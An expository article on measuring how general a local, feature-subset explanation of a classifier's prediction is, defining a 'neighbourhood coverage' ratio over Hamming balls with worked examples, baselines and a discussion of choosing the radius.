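# Measuring how general a local explanation is: coverage over nearby inputs under Hamming distance

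## What the score measures and the ideas it needs

Neighbourhood coverage measures how general a local explanation is. A local explanation gives the reason for a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The score is the share of similar inputs with the same prediction for which the same reason would also be sufficient. The ratio has no settled name or single agreed source, and "neighbourhood coverage" is a descriptive label.

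Suppose a lender's model uses ten yes/no facts about each applicant. It approves anyone with at least two of these three: a stable income, a low ratio of debt to income, and a co-signer. The other seven facts don't affect the decision. Ana has all three, so she is approved, and the lender gives "stable income and low debt" as the explanation. This is correct, and those two facts alone would have been enough. For how many approved applicants similar to Ana would the same explanation also be correct?

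Ten possible applicants differ from Ana in exactly one fact, and the model approves all ten. Eight of them share her stable income and low debt, so her explanation fits them too. The ninth lacks a stable income and is approved because of low debt and a co-signer, so her explanation doesn't fit him. The tenth has high debt, so it doesn't fit that applicant either. Counting Ana, her explanation fits nine applicants out of eleven, or 82 per cent.

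### Classifiers and reasons

The lender's model is a classifier, a function f that takes a list x of n feature values and returns a class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of explanation methods with logical guarantees, gives each feature its own set of possible values, so a model can have both yes/no features and features with three or twenty values.

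*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation as a simple model that approximates the classifier wherever people intend to use it, and a local explanation as one that has to do so only within a fixed radius of one input. Ana's explanation is a feature-subset explanation rather than a model. It consists of a set S of features whose values in x serve as the reason for the prediction, and it fits another input z if z has the same values as x on every feature in S. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues call this relation "covering" in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024). They blank out every value of x outside S, and what remains covers z if z matches it on every feature that isn't blank.

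A reason is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class as x. If a reason is not sufficient, an input z can fit it and still get a different class. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) illustrate sufficient reasons in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* with a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are not high. He has two sufficient reasons, the exam with his work experience and the exam with his earlier application. Susan, a first-time applicant without work experience, is admitted because she passed the exam and has high grades. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two inputs sharing a sufficient reason must get the same decision, but inputs with the same decision need not share a sufficient reason, as Greg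 and Susan show. Neighbourhood coverage counts how often the same decision comes with one particular reason among inputs close to x.

Authors disagree on whether a sufficient reason must also be minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth require it. Marques-Silva calls a set with the guarantee alone a "weak abductive explanation" and keeps "abductive explanation" for the minimal ones. The definition in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) also has both clauses, and the paper gives the reason for the second: without it, the set of all features would trivially qualify. (Without the word "minimal", a sufficient reason below is any set with the guarantee.)

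This matters for a measure of generality because the set of all features fits only one input, x itself. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions with five yes/no features. The branch that leads to one of its predictions tests all five, so an explanation that uses the whole branch fits only one of the 32 possible inputs. Two of the features are enough to guarantee the prediction, and an explanation that uses only those two fits eight inputs.

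Even a minimal reason can be narrow if it fixes features at exact values. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, compare a medical finding that holds for patients 180 cm tall and aged 56 with one that holds for heights of 175 to 185 cm and ages of 50 to 60. The second is more useful, and they propose two ways to widen exact values into ranges without losing the guarantee. The more gradual method covered up to 72.6 per cent more instances than the quicker one but took about 56 per cent more computing time. Yes/no features have no ranges to widen, so a reason that uses them can cover more inputs only by dropping features.

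### Hamming distance and the ball around an input

"Similar" needs a definition, and the simplest one for discrete features is Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. Marques-Silva chooses it because features are so diverse. Marital status and income band have no common scale, but one can always ask whether two applicants have the same value. (The formula as printed in his survey counts the features on which two inputs agree, which is evidently a slip.)

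The Hamming ball of radius r around x contains every input that differs from x on at most r features, x included. The inputs at distance exactly i form shell i. With yes/no features, picking a member of shell i just means picking which i features to flip, so the shell has C(n,i) members, the number of ways to choose i things from n. Adding up the shells gives the size of the ball:

V(n,r) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,r)

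For ten features, that is 1 + 10 = 11 inputs at radius 1. Flipping two features adds 45 inputs, for a total of 56 at radius 2, and flipping three adds 120, for a total of 176 at radius 3, out of 1,024 possible inputs. The size does not depend on the centre, as *On Iiro Honkala's contributions to identifying codes* (2024) notes, so Ana and an applicant whom the model rejects have the same number of neighbours. They differ in how many of those neighbours share their class.

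If every feature has q possible values instead of two, each of the i changed features can take any of the q − 1 values that differ from its value in x. Shell i then has C(n,i)(q − 1)^i members, and the size of the ball is still the sum of the sizes of its shells. Florath (2026) proved the formula in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4*. He also illustrates the radius-1 case with a rook on a q × q board, which covers its own square and every square that differs from it in one coordinate. A chessboard corresponds to two features with eight values each, so the rook covers 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 squares.

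Balls grow much faster once features have more than two values, as the sizes for ten features show:

| Radius | Yes/no features | Features with three values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 56 | 201 |
| 3 | 176 | 1,161 |
| 10 (all inputs) | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Most of the inputs in these small balls lie at the edge, so an average over the ball is mostly an average over its outermost shell. At radius 2, 45 of the 56 yes/no inputs are at distance exactly 2, and with three values it is 180 of 201. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how this kind of imbalance can mislead. It measured fidelity, which is how well a simple stand-in model reproduces the real one, rather than coverage. Most of the sampled points were some way from the explained input, where the stand-in happened to do better, so the score for the whole neighbourhood was markedly higher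 than the score close to the input. I expect any measure that averages over a neighbourhood to be open to the same problem.

### The score in words

The neighbourhood coverage of an explanation is the fraction of inputs it fits, counting only those in the ball around x that f puts in the same class as x. For Ana, this was nine out of eleven at radius 1. At radius 2 the ball has 56 applicants. The model rejects the three who lack two of the three facts that matter, and Ana's explanation fits 37 of the remaining 53, or 70 per cent.

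The count excludes the rejected applicants because a reason for approval cannot explain a rejection. If they were included, every explanation near a decision boundary would score badly, whatever features it named. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists metrics for whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and some of them also compare only inputs with the same predicted label. An explanation that is not a sufficient reason may also fit neighbours of the other class. Coverage does not count those neighbours, so it needs to be reported with local precision (the fraction of fitted inputs in the ball that have the same class as x).

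The score gives a user some idea of how far a reason can be reused. A loan officer who has read Ana's explanation and is turning to the next file can use the fact that it serves for nine of the eleven approved applicants within one change of her. Without such a figure, people have to guess, and they seem to overestimate. In the user study reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), people tended to over-generalise from explanations and appeared unaware of their limits. Explanations that were easy to understand were more prone to misreading, so clearer wording alone is unlikely to fix this. The literature review in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) likewise cites studies in which non-experts formed global beliefs from local explanations. These findings do not show that a coverage figure would correct the habit.

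There is also a theoretical argument for reporting reach. Gradient explanations describe how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that such an explanation can be uninformative about the model by itself but become informative once the user also knows that it stays stable nearby. Coverage differs from stability, but it gives the user the same sort of extra knowledge.

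*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) introduces POEM, an image-explanation system that saves time by reusing explanations computed in advance. For a new image, POEM looks for the closest stored case and reuses its explanation only if the classifier gives both images the same class and both follow the same branch of the stored decision tree. Otherwise, it computes a new explanation and stores it. These conditions closely resemble the two tests in neighbourhood coverage, same class and same reason, so a system like POEM could often reuse an explanation with high coverage.

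### Why only nearby inputs count

A reason that fits few inputs overall can still fit a large share of those similar to x. With ten yes/no features, a reason that names five of them fits 32 of the 1,024 possible inputs, about 3 per cent. It fits six of the eleven inputs that differ from x in at most one feature, counting x itself.

Marques-Silva's survey contains a classifier small enough to check the effect by hand. It decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills, teeth, beak and length, where length has three possible values and the other features have two. It labels an animal a dolphin if the animal has no gills and either many teeth or a length other than 4. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, the only minimal sufficient reason is "no gills, length 5". The classifier labels ten of the 24 possible animals as dolphins, and the reason fits four of those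 ten, or 40 per cent. Six inputs, including the animal itself, differ from it in at most one feature. The classifier labels four of them as dolphins, and the reason fits three of those four, or 75 per cent.

Some of that rise is automatic. An input one change away from x matches x on everything else, so any short reason will fit most such inputs, and 75 per cent at radius 1 is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the local figure is the one a user of a local explanation needs. Ana's loan officer wants to know about the next applicant who resembles Ana, and a percentage over all possible combinations of facts mostly describes people who don't resemble her.

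Locality also changes what counts as a reason. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the prediction only for inputs within a stated distance of x. They present these as a rigorous version of what other researchers loosely call "local". In their example, a classifier with three numerical features, the unrestricted guarantee requires fixing all three. If the feature values may change by no more than 1 in total, fixing the first feature is enough. This example measures distance as the sum of the changes. Under Hamming distance, a radius equal to the number of features gives the unrestricted definition.

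Ana's case is more extreme. No single change to her application leads to a rejection, so at radius 1 the empty set of features already guarantees approval. This empty explanation would have 100 per cent coverage but be of no use to her.

### Where the concern comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, named three properties that an explanation has to balance. Coverage is how often people think they can predict what the model will do, precision is how accurate those predictions are, and effort is the work of understanding or applying the explanation. A model simple enough to read in full has perfect coverage, but in complex domains its simplicity usually makes it less accurate. Local explanations give up some coverage but can be precise and easy to read even when the model is very complex.

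"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" criticizes local explanations for not showing how much coverage they give up. Its example is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The paper explains one prediction with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input. The explanation listed which features counted for and against the prediction, but didn't show which other people it applied to. The paper proposes "anchors" instead, which are if-then rules that apply exactly where their conditions hold. LIME explanations have no such boundary, so to compare the two methods, the paper assumes that a LIME explanation covers every input within some distance of the original, and then varies the distance.

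## Writing down the quantity to be measured

Let B be the Hamming ball of radius r around x. The neighbourhood coverage of a set of features S is

coverage(S) = |{z in B : f(z) = f(x) and z agrees with x on S}| / |{z in B : f(z) = f(x)}|

The bars stand for the number of inputs in a set. The input x belongs to both sets, so neither number is zero. If N inputs in the ball share the class of x, the explanation that names every feature gets the lowest possible score, 1/N. The empty explanation fits every input and scores 1.

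No paper seems to define exactly this ratio, but its parts appear in existing work. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) define the coverage of a set of feature values within any collection of inputs X as the members of X that have those values. If X is the set of same-class neighbours, this coverage is the set of inputs counted in the numerator. They compare coverages by set inclusion and do not compute fractions. Their result that removing a feature from S can never lower its coverage holds for any X, so it also applies here. The other main part, a Hamming ball around the explained input, appears in the "localized" explanations that Marques-Silva sketches near the end of his survey.

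Searching for the word "coverage" doesn't help much in finding earlier versions of this quantity. *Unifying VXAI* sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, only two of which concern coverage. In that review, coverage is the requirement that a method produce an explanation for everything it is supposed to explain, which has little to do with how widely a single explanation applies.

### A model with five features

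This example is small enough to work through by hand. The model has five yes/no features, and f(z) = 1 if z1 and z2 are both 1, or if z3, z4 and z5 are all 1. The input to explain is x = 11111, and the radius is 2.

The ball contains x, five inputs with one change and ten with two, which makes 16 in total. A single change can break only one of the two conditions, so x and all five inputs at distance 1 are in class 1. Two changes break both conditions only when one is to feature 1 or 2 and the other is to feature 3, 4 or 5. There are six such pairs, so the other four inputs at distance 2 stay in class 1, and N = 1 + 5 + 4 = 10.

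The prediction has two minimal sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {3,4,5}. The reason {1,2} fits x and every input that differs from x only on features 3, 4 and 5. The ball contains 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 of these inputs, all in class 1. The reason {3,4,5} fits 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 inputs in the ball. The table also includes some explanations that are not minimal sufficient reasons.

| Explanation | Inputs fitted in the ball | Of these, in class 1 | Coverage | Local precision |
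|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 7 | 7 | 7/10 | 7/7 |
| {3,4,5} | 4 | 4 | 4/10 | 4/4 |
| {1} | 11 | 8 | 8/10 | 8/11 |
| {3} | 11 | 7 | 7/10 | 7/11 |
| {1,3} | 7 | 5 | 5/10 | 5/7 |
| All five features | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/1 |
| None | 16 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/16 |

### Why the denominator leaves out the other class

One reason to leave out the other class is that grounds for an approval cannot explain a rejection, as Ana's case showed. Another is that including it would lower every score near a decision boundary. Dividing by the whole ball would give {1,2} a score of 7/16, which is 7/10 multiplied by 10/16. Only the 7/10 depends on the explanation, since 10/16 is the share of the ball that has the class of x and is the same for every explanation of x.

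Rocha Filho and colleagues use a score with the larger denominator. For each explained input, they generate 100 copies with every feature value slightly perturbed and report the share that the explanation covers. Their explanations are guaranteed, so every covered copy has the same class as the original input. Of the copies that aren't covered, some get the same class for another reason and others get a different class. This did not affect their experiment because they compared two methods on the same copies of the same inputs, so the extra factor, the share of copies with the same class, was equal for both methods. It would matter when comparing explanations of different inputs.

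Restricting the denominator to one class is standard for if-then rules. *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) defines the "covering" of a rule as the proportion of samples in the rule's class that satisfy the rule, and its "error" as the proportion of samples outside the class that satisfy it. Both are computed over a dataset. If we replace the dataset with the Hamming ball, and the rule with "if z agrees with x on S, predict f(x)", covering becomes neighbourhood coverage. For {1} in the example, covering is 8/10, and error is 3/6 because the explanation also fits three of the six inputs in class 0.

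In machine learning, this quantity is called recall. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example of rules that predict whether an image has a certain visual feature. Of 4,000 images with the feature, one rule matches 2,900 and another matches the remaining 1,100, so their recalls are 72.5 and 27.5 per cent. A same-class neighbour that fits S corresponds to an image the rule matches (a true positive), and one that doesn't fit S corresponds to an image the rule misses (a false negative). Neighbourhood coverage is therefore a local recall that treats the model's own outputs as the truth, whether or not the model is right about Ana.

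The closest published measure is probably the "individual coverage" of Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They explain an image classifier's predictions with minimal sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship. Individual coverage is the share of images to which one such explanation applies, among the images with the same true label and the same prediction. These images can come from anywhere in the dataset, not just from a neighbourhood of one input. When they pooled images from several behaviours (combinations of true label and prediction) in the denominator, the individual coverages fell considerably. They take the drop as a sign that the explanations are specific to the behaviour they came from. It also shows how much a score of this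 kind depends on which inputs are counted in the denominator.

### Local precision

Recall is easy to maximize, since a rule that always fires catches everything. In the example, the empty explanation scores 10/10 and gives no reason at all. Local precision puts a price on this. It has the same numerator as coverage but divides by everything that the explanation fits in the ball:

precision(S) = |{z in B : f(z) = f(x) and z agrees with x on S}| / |{z in B : z agrees with x on S}|

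For the empty explanation it is 10/16. It also distinguishes {3} from {1,2}, which coverage alone cannot do because both have coverage 7/10. Every input in the ball that fits {1,2} is in class 1, but four of the eleven that fit {3} are not.

Koriche and colleagues define "precision error" as the probability that a random input gets a different class from x, given that it agrees with x on S. They allow any probability distribution over inputs, and mention one concentrated on the neighbourhood of x as an interesting case. If the distribution is uniform over the ball and zero outside it, local precision is one minus their error. Local precision is 1 when every input within the chosen Hamming distance that agrees with x on S gets the class of x, which is the condition in Marques-Silva's definition of a localized explanation.

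An explanation can be useful without perfect precision. For the earlier tic-tac-toe decision tree, Marques-Silva drops one feature from the two-feature sufficient reason. The remaining feature fits 16 inputs instead of eight, and 14 of the 16 get the same prediction, a precision of 87.5 per cent over the whole input space. The single feature is therefore an acceptable explanation if the minimum precision is set at 85 per cent.

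Anchors, the rule-based method from the previous section, handles the trade-off with a precision threshold. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the procedure as a search for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high probability. Coverage there means the size of the region where the rule applies, whatever the class. The same procedure works with neighbourhood coverage. In the five-feature example, if the required precision is 95 per cent, the best explanation is {1,2}, with coverage 7/10. At 70 per cent it is {1} or {2}, with coverage 8/10, and at 60 per cent it is the empty explanation.

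Adding a feature to an explanation can only lower its coverage or leave it unchanged, whereas precision often rises but can also fall. Adding feature 3 to {1} lowers coverage and also slightly lowers precision, from 8/11 (73 per cent) to 5/7 (71 per cent), because it removes three of the correct fits and only one of the wrong ones.

### Two readings of "share the explanation"

The formula counts z if the reason given for x fits z. We call this the "fit reading". People who say that two inputs "share an explanation" may instead mean that the explainer, when run on z, returns the same reason it returned for x. We call this the "rerun reading".

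*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) formalizes this distinction in order to test whether explanations reflect the model. In one of its examples, a classifier labels landscape photographs by habitat. It labels one picture "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". A second picture also contains a zebra, but the explainer returns "contains a baobab tree" for it. The two pictures share the zebra explanation on the fit reading, because it holds for both, but not on the rerun reading, because the explainer returns something else for the second.

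The fit reading needs explanations with a checkable scope. Dasgupta and colleagues call explanations "intelligible" if one can tell, for any input, whether a given explanation applies to it. This is easy to check for a feature-subset explanation by comparing feature values. A LIME explanation may not be intelligible, since it doesn't clearly specify which inputs it applies to.

For feature-subset explanations, the rerun count can never exceed the fit count. If the explainer returns the features S for z, with the same values they have in x, then z has those values and so fits. The values must match as well as the feature names, because "high debt" and "low debt" are different reasons. Canizales and colleagues similarly give each concept a sign, according to whether it is positively or negatively present in the image, and count two explanations as the same only if the signs match too.

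The counts are equal when each input fits exactly one explanation. Decision trees are the standard example, provided the explanation of an input is the full path from the root to its leaf. An input satisfies the conditions on a path only if it ends up in that leaf, and the explainer then returns that path. For most other explainers, several explanations can fit the same input, and the rerun reading then has two problems.

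One is computing time. The fit reading needs one model call per neighbour and a comparison of a few values. The rerun reading also needs a full run of the explainer for every same-class neighbour. For a small neural network with 34 features, Rocha Filho and colleagues report an average of 1.94 seconds per explanation with the quicker of their two methods. Their features are continuous, so this figure is only a rough guide to the time needed with yes/no features. A radius-2 ball over 34 yes/no features holds 596 inputs, so a single coverage figure could require up to 595 further runs, which would take about 19 minutes at that speed.

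The other, more serious problem is that an input can have several valid reasons, so "the reason for z" is undefined until the explainer picks one. *ExplAIner* (2026) gives a case with four features, in which the input 1111 has two minimal sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {1,3,4}. In the five-feature example, 11111 has {1,2} and {3,4,5}, and which one an explainer returns may depend on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary. The usual deletion procedure, which Rocha Filho and colleagues use as their starting point, begins with all the features, goes through them one at a time, and drops each one if the guarantee still holds without it. If it goes through 11111 from feature 1 to feature 5, it drops 1 and 2 and returns {3,4,5}. In the opposite order, it drops 5, 4 and 3 and returns {1,2}.

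For the same model, input and explanation, the order of deletion can change the rerun score when 11111 is a neighbour of the input being explained. Take 11011 as the centre, again with radius 2. Its only minimal sufficient reason is {1,2}. Nine inputs in its ball are in class 1, and {1,2} fits seven of them, so its coverage on the fit reading is 7/9. Six of those seven have no other minimal reason, but the seventh, 11111, also has {3,4,5}. If the deletion procedure starts from feature 5, it returns {1,2} for 11111, and the rerun score is also 7/9. If it starts from feature 1, it returns {3,4,5}, and the rerun score is 6/9.

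A tie-breaking rule such as "always return the shortest reason" would not settle every case. Cooper and Amgoud use a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 if either feature is 1. For the input 11, each feature alone is a minimal sufficient reason, and the two are equally short. Larger models can have many valid reasons. Canizales and colleagues typically found hundreds per image. For satellite photographs of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, one of their algorithms found more than 10,000 per image on average.

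We can repair the rerun reading by asking whether S is among the minimal sufficient reasons for z. Canizales and colleagues count this way, to the extent that their algorithms list all the reasons. For minimal reasons with a guarantee over the whole input space, however, the repaired version is equivalent to the fit reading. Whether a set of feature values guarantees a class, and whether any of those values is superfluous, depends only on the values and f, not on the input they came from. So if S is a minimal sufficient reason for x and z agrees with x on S, then S is also a minimal sufficient reason for z, and there is no need to run the explainer on z.

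This argument does not apply to Huang and Marques-Silva's distance-restricted explanations, whose guarantee holds only within a stated distance of x. No single change moves 11111 out of class 1, so the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for it at radius 1. The neighbour 01111 trivially agrees with x on the empty set, but the empty set is not a sufficient reason for 01111 at radius 1, because changing feature 3 puts it in class 0. For these explanations, "the reason fits z" means only that z lies in the ball around x and matches x on the features in the reason.

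The rerun reading is useful for measuring how steady an explainer is from one input to the next. For measuring the generality of one explanation, the fit reading takes less computation and has a definite answer, so "coverage" below always refers to the fit reading.

### Sufficient reasons rank by length alone

With yes/no features, neighbourhood coverage has a property that limits what it can add. Suppose S has s features and is sufficient within the ball. The inputs in the ball that agree with x on S are exactly those that one can reach by flipping at most r of the other n − s features. By the formula for the size of a ball, there are V(n − s, r) of them. Because S is sufficient within the ball, all of them have the class of x, so they all belong in the numerator. Hence

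coverage(S) = V(n − s, r) / N

whatever the model f is. The denominator N depends on f, x and r but not on S, so it is the same for every explanation of x. For any radius of at least 1, V(n − s, r) shrinks each time s grows by one. Among the reasons for one input that are sufficient within the ball, then, ranking by coverage is the same as ranking by length, and reasons of equal length always tie.

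In the five-feature example, the numerators are V(3,2) = 7 for {1,2} and V(2,2) = 4 for {3,4,5}, as counted above. The result also lets us compare the coverage of reasons without looking at the classifier. For example, the two reasons in *ExplAIner* have two and three features out of four. If those features are yes/no, the shorter reason fits V(2,2) = 4 inputs at radius 2 and the longer one fits V(1,2) = 2, so the shorter reason has twice the coverage.

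Coverage also has a floor. N can't be larger than the whole ball, so a sufficient reason always has a coverage of at least V(n − s, r)/V(n, r). For a model with 20 yes/no features and a radius of 2, the floor is 154/211, or 73 per cent, for any sufficient reason with three features. With six features it is 106/211, or 50 per cent. Reporting that a three-feature sufficient reason covers 75 per cent of same-class neighbours in such a model therefore adds very little to reporting that it has three features.

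This is a reason to be a little cautious about findings that short explanations are more general. Canizales and colleagues found that explanations with one or two concepts had higher individual coverage than longer ones, across their models and datasets. They suggest that short explanations are more likely to capture the broad patterns in a model's behaviour, which may be right. Their setting also differs from this one, because they test sufficiency separately for each image and length does not determine how many images an explanation covers. Even so, a shorter list of conditions is easier to satisfy, which probably accounts for some of the difference in coverage.

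### When coverage adds something

If all features are yes/no and the only candidates are sufficient reasons for one input, one can count features instead of calculating coverage. In other cases, the coverage score can provide more information than the feature count.

Imprecise explanations of the same length can differ in coverage. In the five-feature example, {1} has 8/10 and {3} has 7/10. With yes/no features, any explanation of s features fits V(n − s, r) inputs in the ball, whether or not it is sufficient, so coverage equals local precision multiplied by V(n − s, r)/N. For {1} this is 8/11 × 11/10 = 8/10. A user who knows the length and local precision of two explanations of the same input can therefore already tell which is more general, and the coverage figures only make the comparison easier to read.

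When features have different numbers of values, a longer reason can be more general than a shorter one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a stable income and low debt, and also anyone who lives in its home region, out of ten regions. An applicant meets all three conditions. The ball of radius 2 around this applicant contains 31 inputs, of which the lender approves 13. The reason "stable income and low debt" leaves the region free to take any of ten values, so it covers ten of the 13, or 77 per cent. The reason "lives in the home region" leaves only the two yes/no features free, so it covers four, or 31 per cent. Both reasons are sufficient, but the longer one is more than twice as general. Fixing a feature with many values rules out many more neighbours than fixing a yes/no feature, and counting features does not account for this difference.

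Constraints between features have a similar effect. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with two yes/no features, being a woman and being pregnant, and a constraint that rules out being pregnant without being a woman. The classifier outputs 1 if either feature is 1. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both minimal sufficient reasons. Two of the possible inputs are in class 1. "Is a woman" fits both and "is pregnant" fits one, so their coverages are 100 and 50 per cent. Without the constraint, their coverages would be equal. Cooper and Amgoud treat the pregnancy reason as redundant, since whatever holds for women in general holds for those who are pregnant, and they use coverage to discard it. Another of their examples has many such redundant reasons. The model has n features and outputs the last one, which is constrained to be 1 exactly when at least half of n (rounded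 down) of the others are 1. With 11 features, the input of all ones has 253 minimal reasons. One is the last feature by itself, which covers every possible input in the class. Each of the other 252 is a set of five features that forces the last one to be 1.

The denominator matters when we compare coverage across inputs. In the five-feature model, the reason {1,2} is valid for many inputs, and for each of them it fits seven inputs within radius 2. But the number of other inputs within that radius that share the class varies, which changes the denominator.

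| Explained input | Class-1 inputs in the ball | Fitted by {1,2} | Coverage of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 11011 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 11000 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

Every class 1 input within two changes of 11000 satisfies {1,2}. For 11111, three neighbours are in class 1 because of features 3, 4 and 5 and do not satisfy {1,2}. The explanation has the same length and perfect precision in all three rows, so neither measure can distinguish them. A higher score in this table does not mean a better explanation, because the explanation is the same in every row. 11000 has the highest coverage partly because fewer of its neighbours are in class 1.

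## Choosing the radius

Ana's explanation covers 82 per cent of the approved applicants within one change of her and 70 per cent of those within two. Only the radius differs between the two figures, so it accounts for the entire drop. Much of the drop would appear with any model, because a larger ball contains more applicants who differ from Ana on the facts her explanation names.

### The constant-class baseline

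The nearest rejected applicant is two changes away from Ana, so all eleven applicants within radius 1 are approved. Her explanation fits nine of them, or 82 per cent, because nine match her on the two facts it contains. Any other pair of facts would also fit nine, even a pair drawn from the seven facts the model ignores, so the 82 per cent is correct but gives no information about how the lender decides.

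In general, an explanation with s yes/no features fits V(n − s, r) of the V(n, r) inputs in the ball. If r is smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input of another class, all of these inputs have the class of x, and

coverage(S) = V(n − s, r) / V(n, r)

The right-hand side depends on the number of features and the radius, but not on f or on which features S contains. It appeared in the previous section as a lower bound for sufficient reasons. It is also useful at larger radii as a constant-class baseline, which is the coverage an explanation of this length would have if f gave every input in the ball the same class.

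With ten yes/no features and an explanation that names three of them, the baseline is 73 per cent at radius 1, 52 per cent at radius 2, 36 per cent at radius 3 and 12.5 per cent at radius 10, where the ball contains every input. A coverage of 60 per cent would be below the baseline at radius 1 but far above it at radius 3, so scores at different radii are not comparable without their baselines.

The next table compares Ana's explanation with one that names two facts the model ignores.

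| Radius | Baseline for two facts | Stable income and low debt | Two irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 66% | 70% | 64% |
| 3 | 53% | 62% | 49% |
| 10 (all inputs) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Ana's explanation does no better than the irrelevant one at radius 1, where its coverage is highest, and twice as well at radius 10, where its coverage is lowest. The irrelevant explanation falls below the baseline at radii 2 and 3 because it holds two irrelevant facts fixed. More of the allowed changes then fall on the three facts that matter, so a slightly larger share of the applicants it fits are rejected than in the ball as a whole.

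Dividing coverage by the baseline gives a ratio with a simple meaning. Coverage equals local precision multiplied by V(n − s, r)/N, so

coverage / baseline = local precision / (N / V(n, r))

The denominator on the right is the share of the ball that has the class of x. Data miners call this kind of ratio "lift". A lift of 1 means that the inputs the explanation fits are no more likely to have the class of x than inputs in the ball overall. In the five-feature example at radius 2, {3} and {1,2} both have a coverage of 70 per cent, but their lifts are 1.02 and 1.60, so {3} gets nearly all of its coverage from being short.

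However, lift can't replace coverage, because every sufficient reason for the same input has a precision of 1 and therefore the same lift. Even the explanation that names all five features has a lift of 1.60, although it fits only x.

The baseline also shows why a radius that suits a small model can be useless for a large one. A change to one randomly chosen feature misses all s features of the explanation with probability 1 − s/n, so for radii much smaller than n the baseline is roughly (1 − s/n)^r. In a model with 100 yes/no features, an explanation that names three has a baseline of 97 per cent at radius 1 and 94 per cent at radius 2, so near-perfect coverage at radius 2 would be unremarkable. The baseline falls to about half only at a radius of about 20.

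If some features have more than two values, the baseline is still the share of the ball that matches x on S, but it depends on which features S contains. In the previous section's example of a lender with ten regions, the baseline is 10/31 (32 per cent) for "stable income and low debt" and 4/31 (13 per cent) for "lives in the home region".

### Why one radius is not enough

The baseline always falls as the radius grows, but coverage can rise or fall. In the five-feature example, the explained input is still 11111, and the nearest input of the other class is two changes away. Each cell gives the coverage, with the baseline in brackets.

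| Radius | Inputs in class 1 | {1,2} | {3,4,5} | {3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 67% (67%) | 50% (50%) | 83% (83%) |
| 2 | 10 of 16 | 70% (44%) | 40% (25%) | 70% (69%) |
| 3 | 11 of 26 | 73% (31%) | 36% (15%) | 64% (58%) |
| 5 (all inputs) | 11 of 32 | 73% (25%) | 36% (13%) | 64% (50%) |

As the radius grows, the coverage of {1,2} rises and that of {3,4,5} falls. An input stays in class 1 if it keeps features 1 and 2, or if it keeps features 3, 4 and 5. Keeping features 1 and 2 leaves three features free to change instead of two, so it accounts for more of the class 1 inputs far from 11111.

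The choice of radius can also reverse a ranking. The explanation {3} has a higher coverage than {1,2} at radius 1, the same coverage at radius 2 and a lower one at radius 3. Someone who looked at only one of these radii could reach any of three conclusions about which explanation is more general. (Sufficient reasons for the same input can't change places like this if all features are yes/no, because their order depends on length alone.)

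This is the argument for a coverage profile, which lists the coverage at several radii instead of one. A profile can also use shells, so that inputs close to x don't dilute the figures for those farther away. At distances 1, 2 and 3, {1,2} fits 60, 75 and 100 per cent of the inputs in class 1, and {3,4,5} fits 40, 25 and 0 per cent. These trends are much steeper than those in the table, but a shell may contain few or no inputs of the right class. The 100 per cent at distance 3 comes from a single input, 11000, and there are no class 1 inputs at distances 4 and 5.

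Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, recommend exploring several radii with the user instead of assuming that one level of locality is right. They study surrogates, which are simple models fitted to a complex one near a single input. In one experiment, they drew circles of different sizes around a point in a dataset with two features and fitted a logistic regression inside each. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, so whether the feature appeared to count for or against the prediction depended on the radius. The reversal between {1,2} and {3} is a similar problem, although a feature-subset explanation has no coefficients to change sign.

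*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound that captures a trade-off for surrogates learned from a fixed sample of data. With wider neighbourhoods, a surrogate has to extrapolate farther and tends to fit less well, but its quality on the sample is a better guide to its quality on new data. Neighbourhood coverage evaluates a given explanation without fitting anything, so overfitting is not a reason to prefer a large ball. The radius can depend on which inputs the user wants to know about.

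### Distance-restricted explanations

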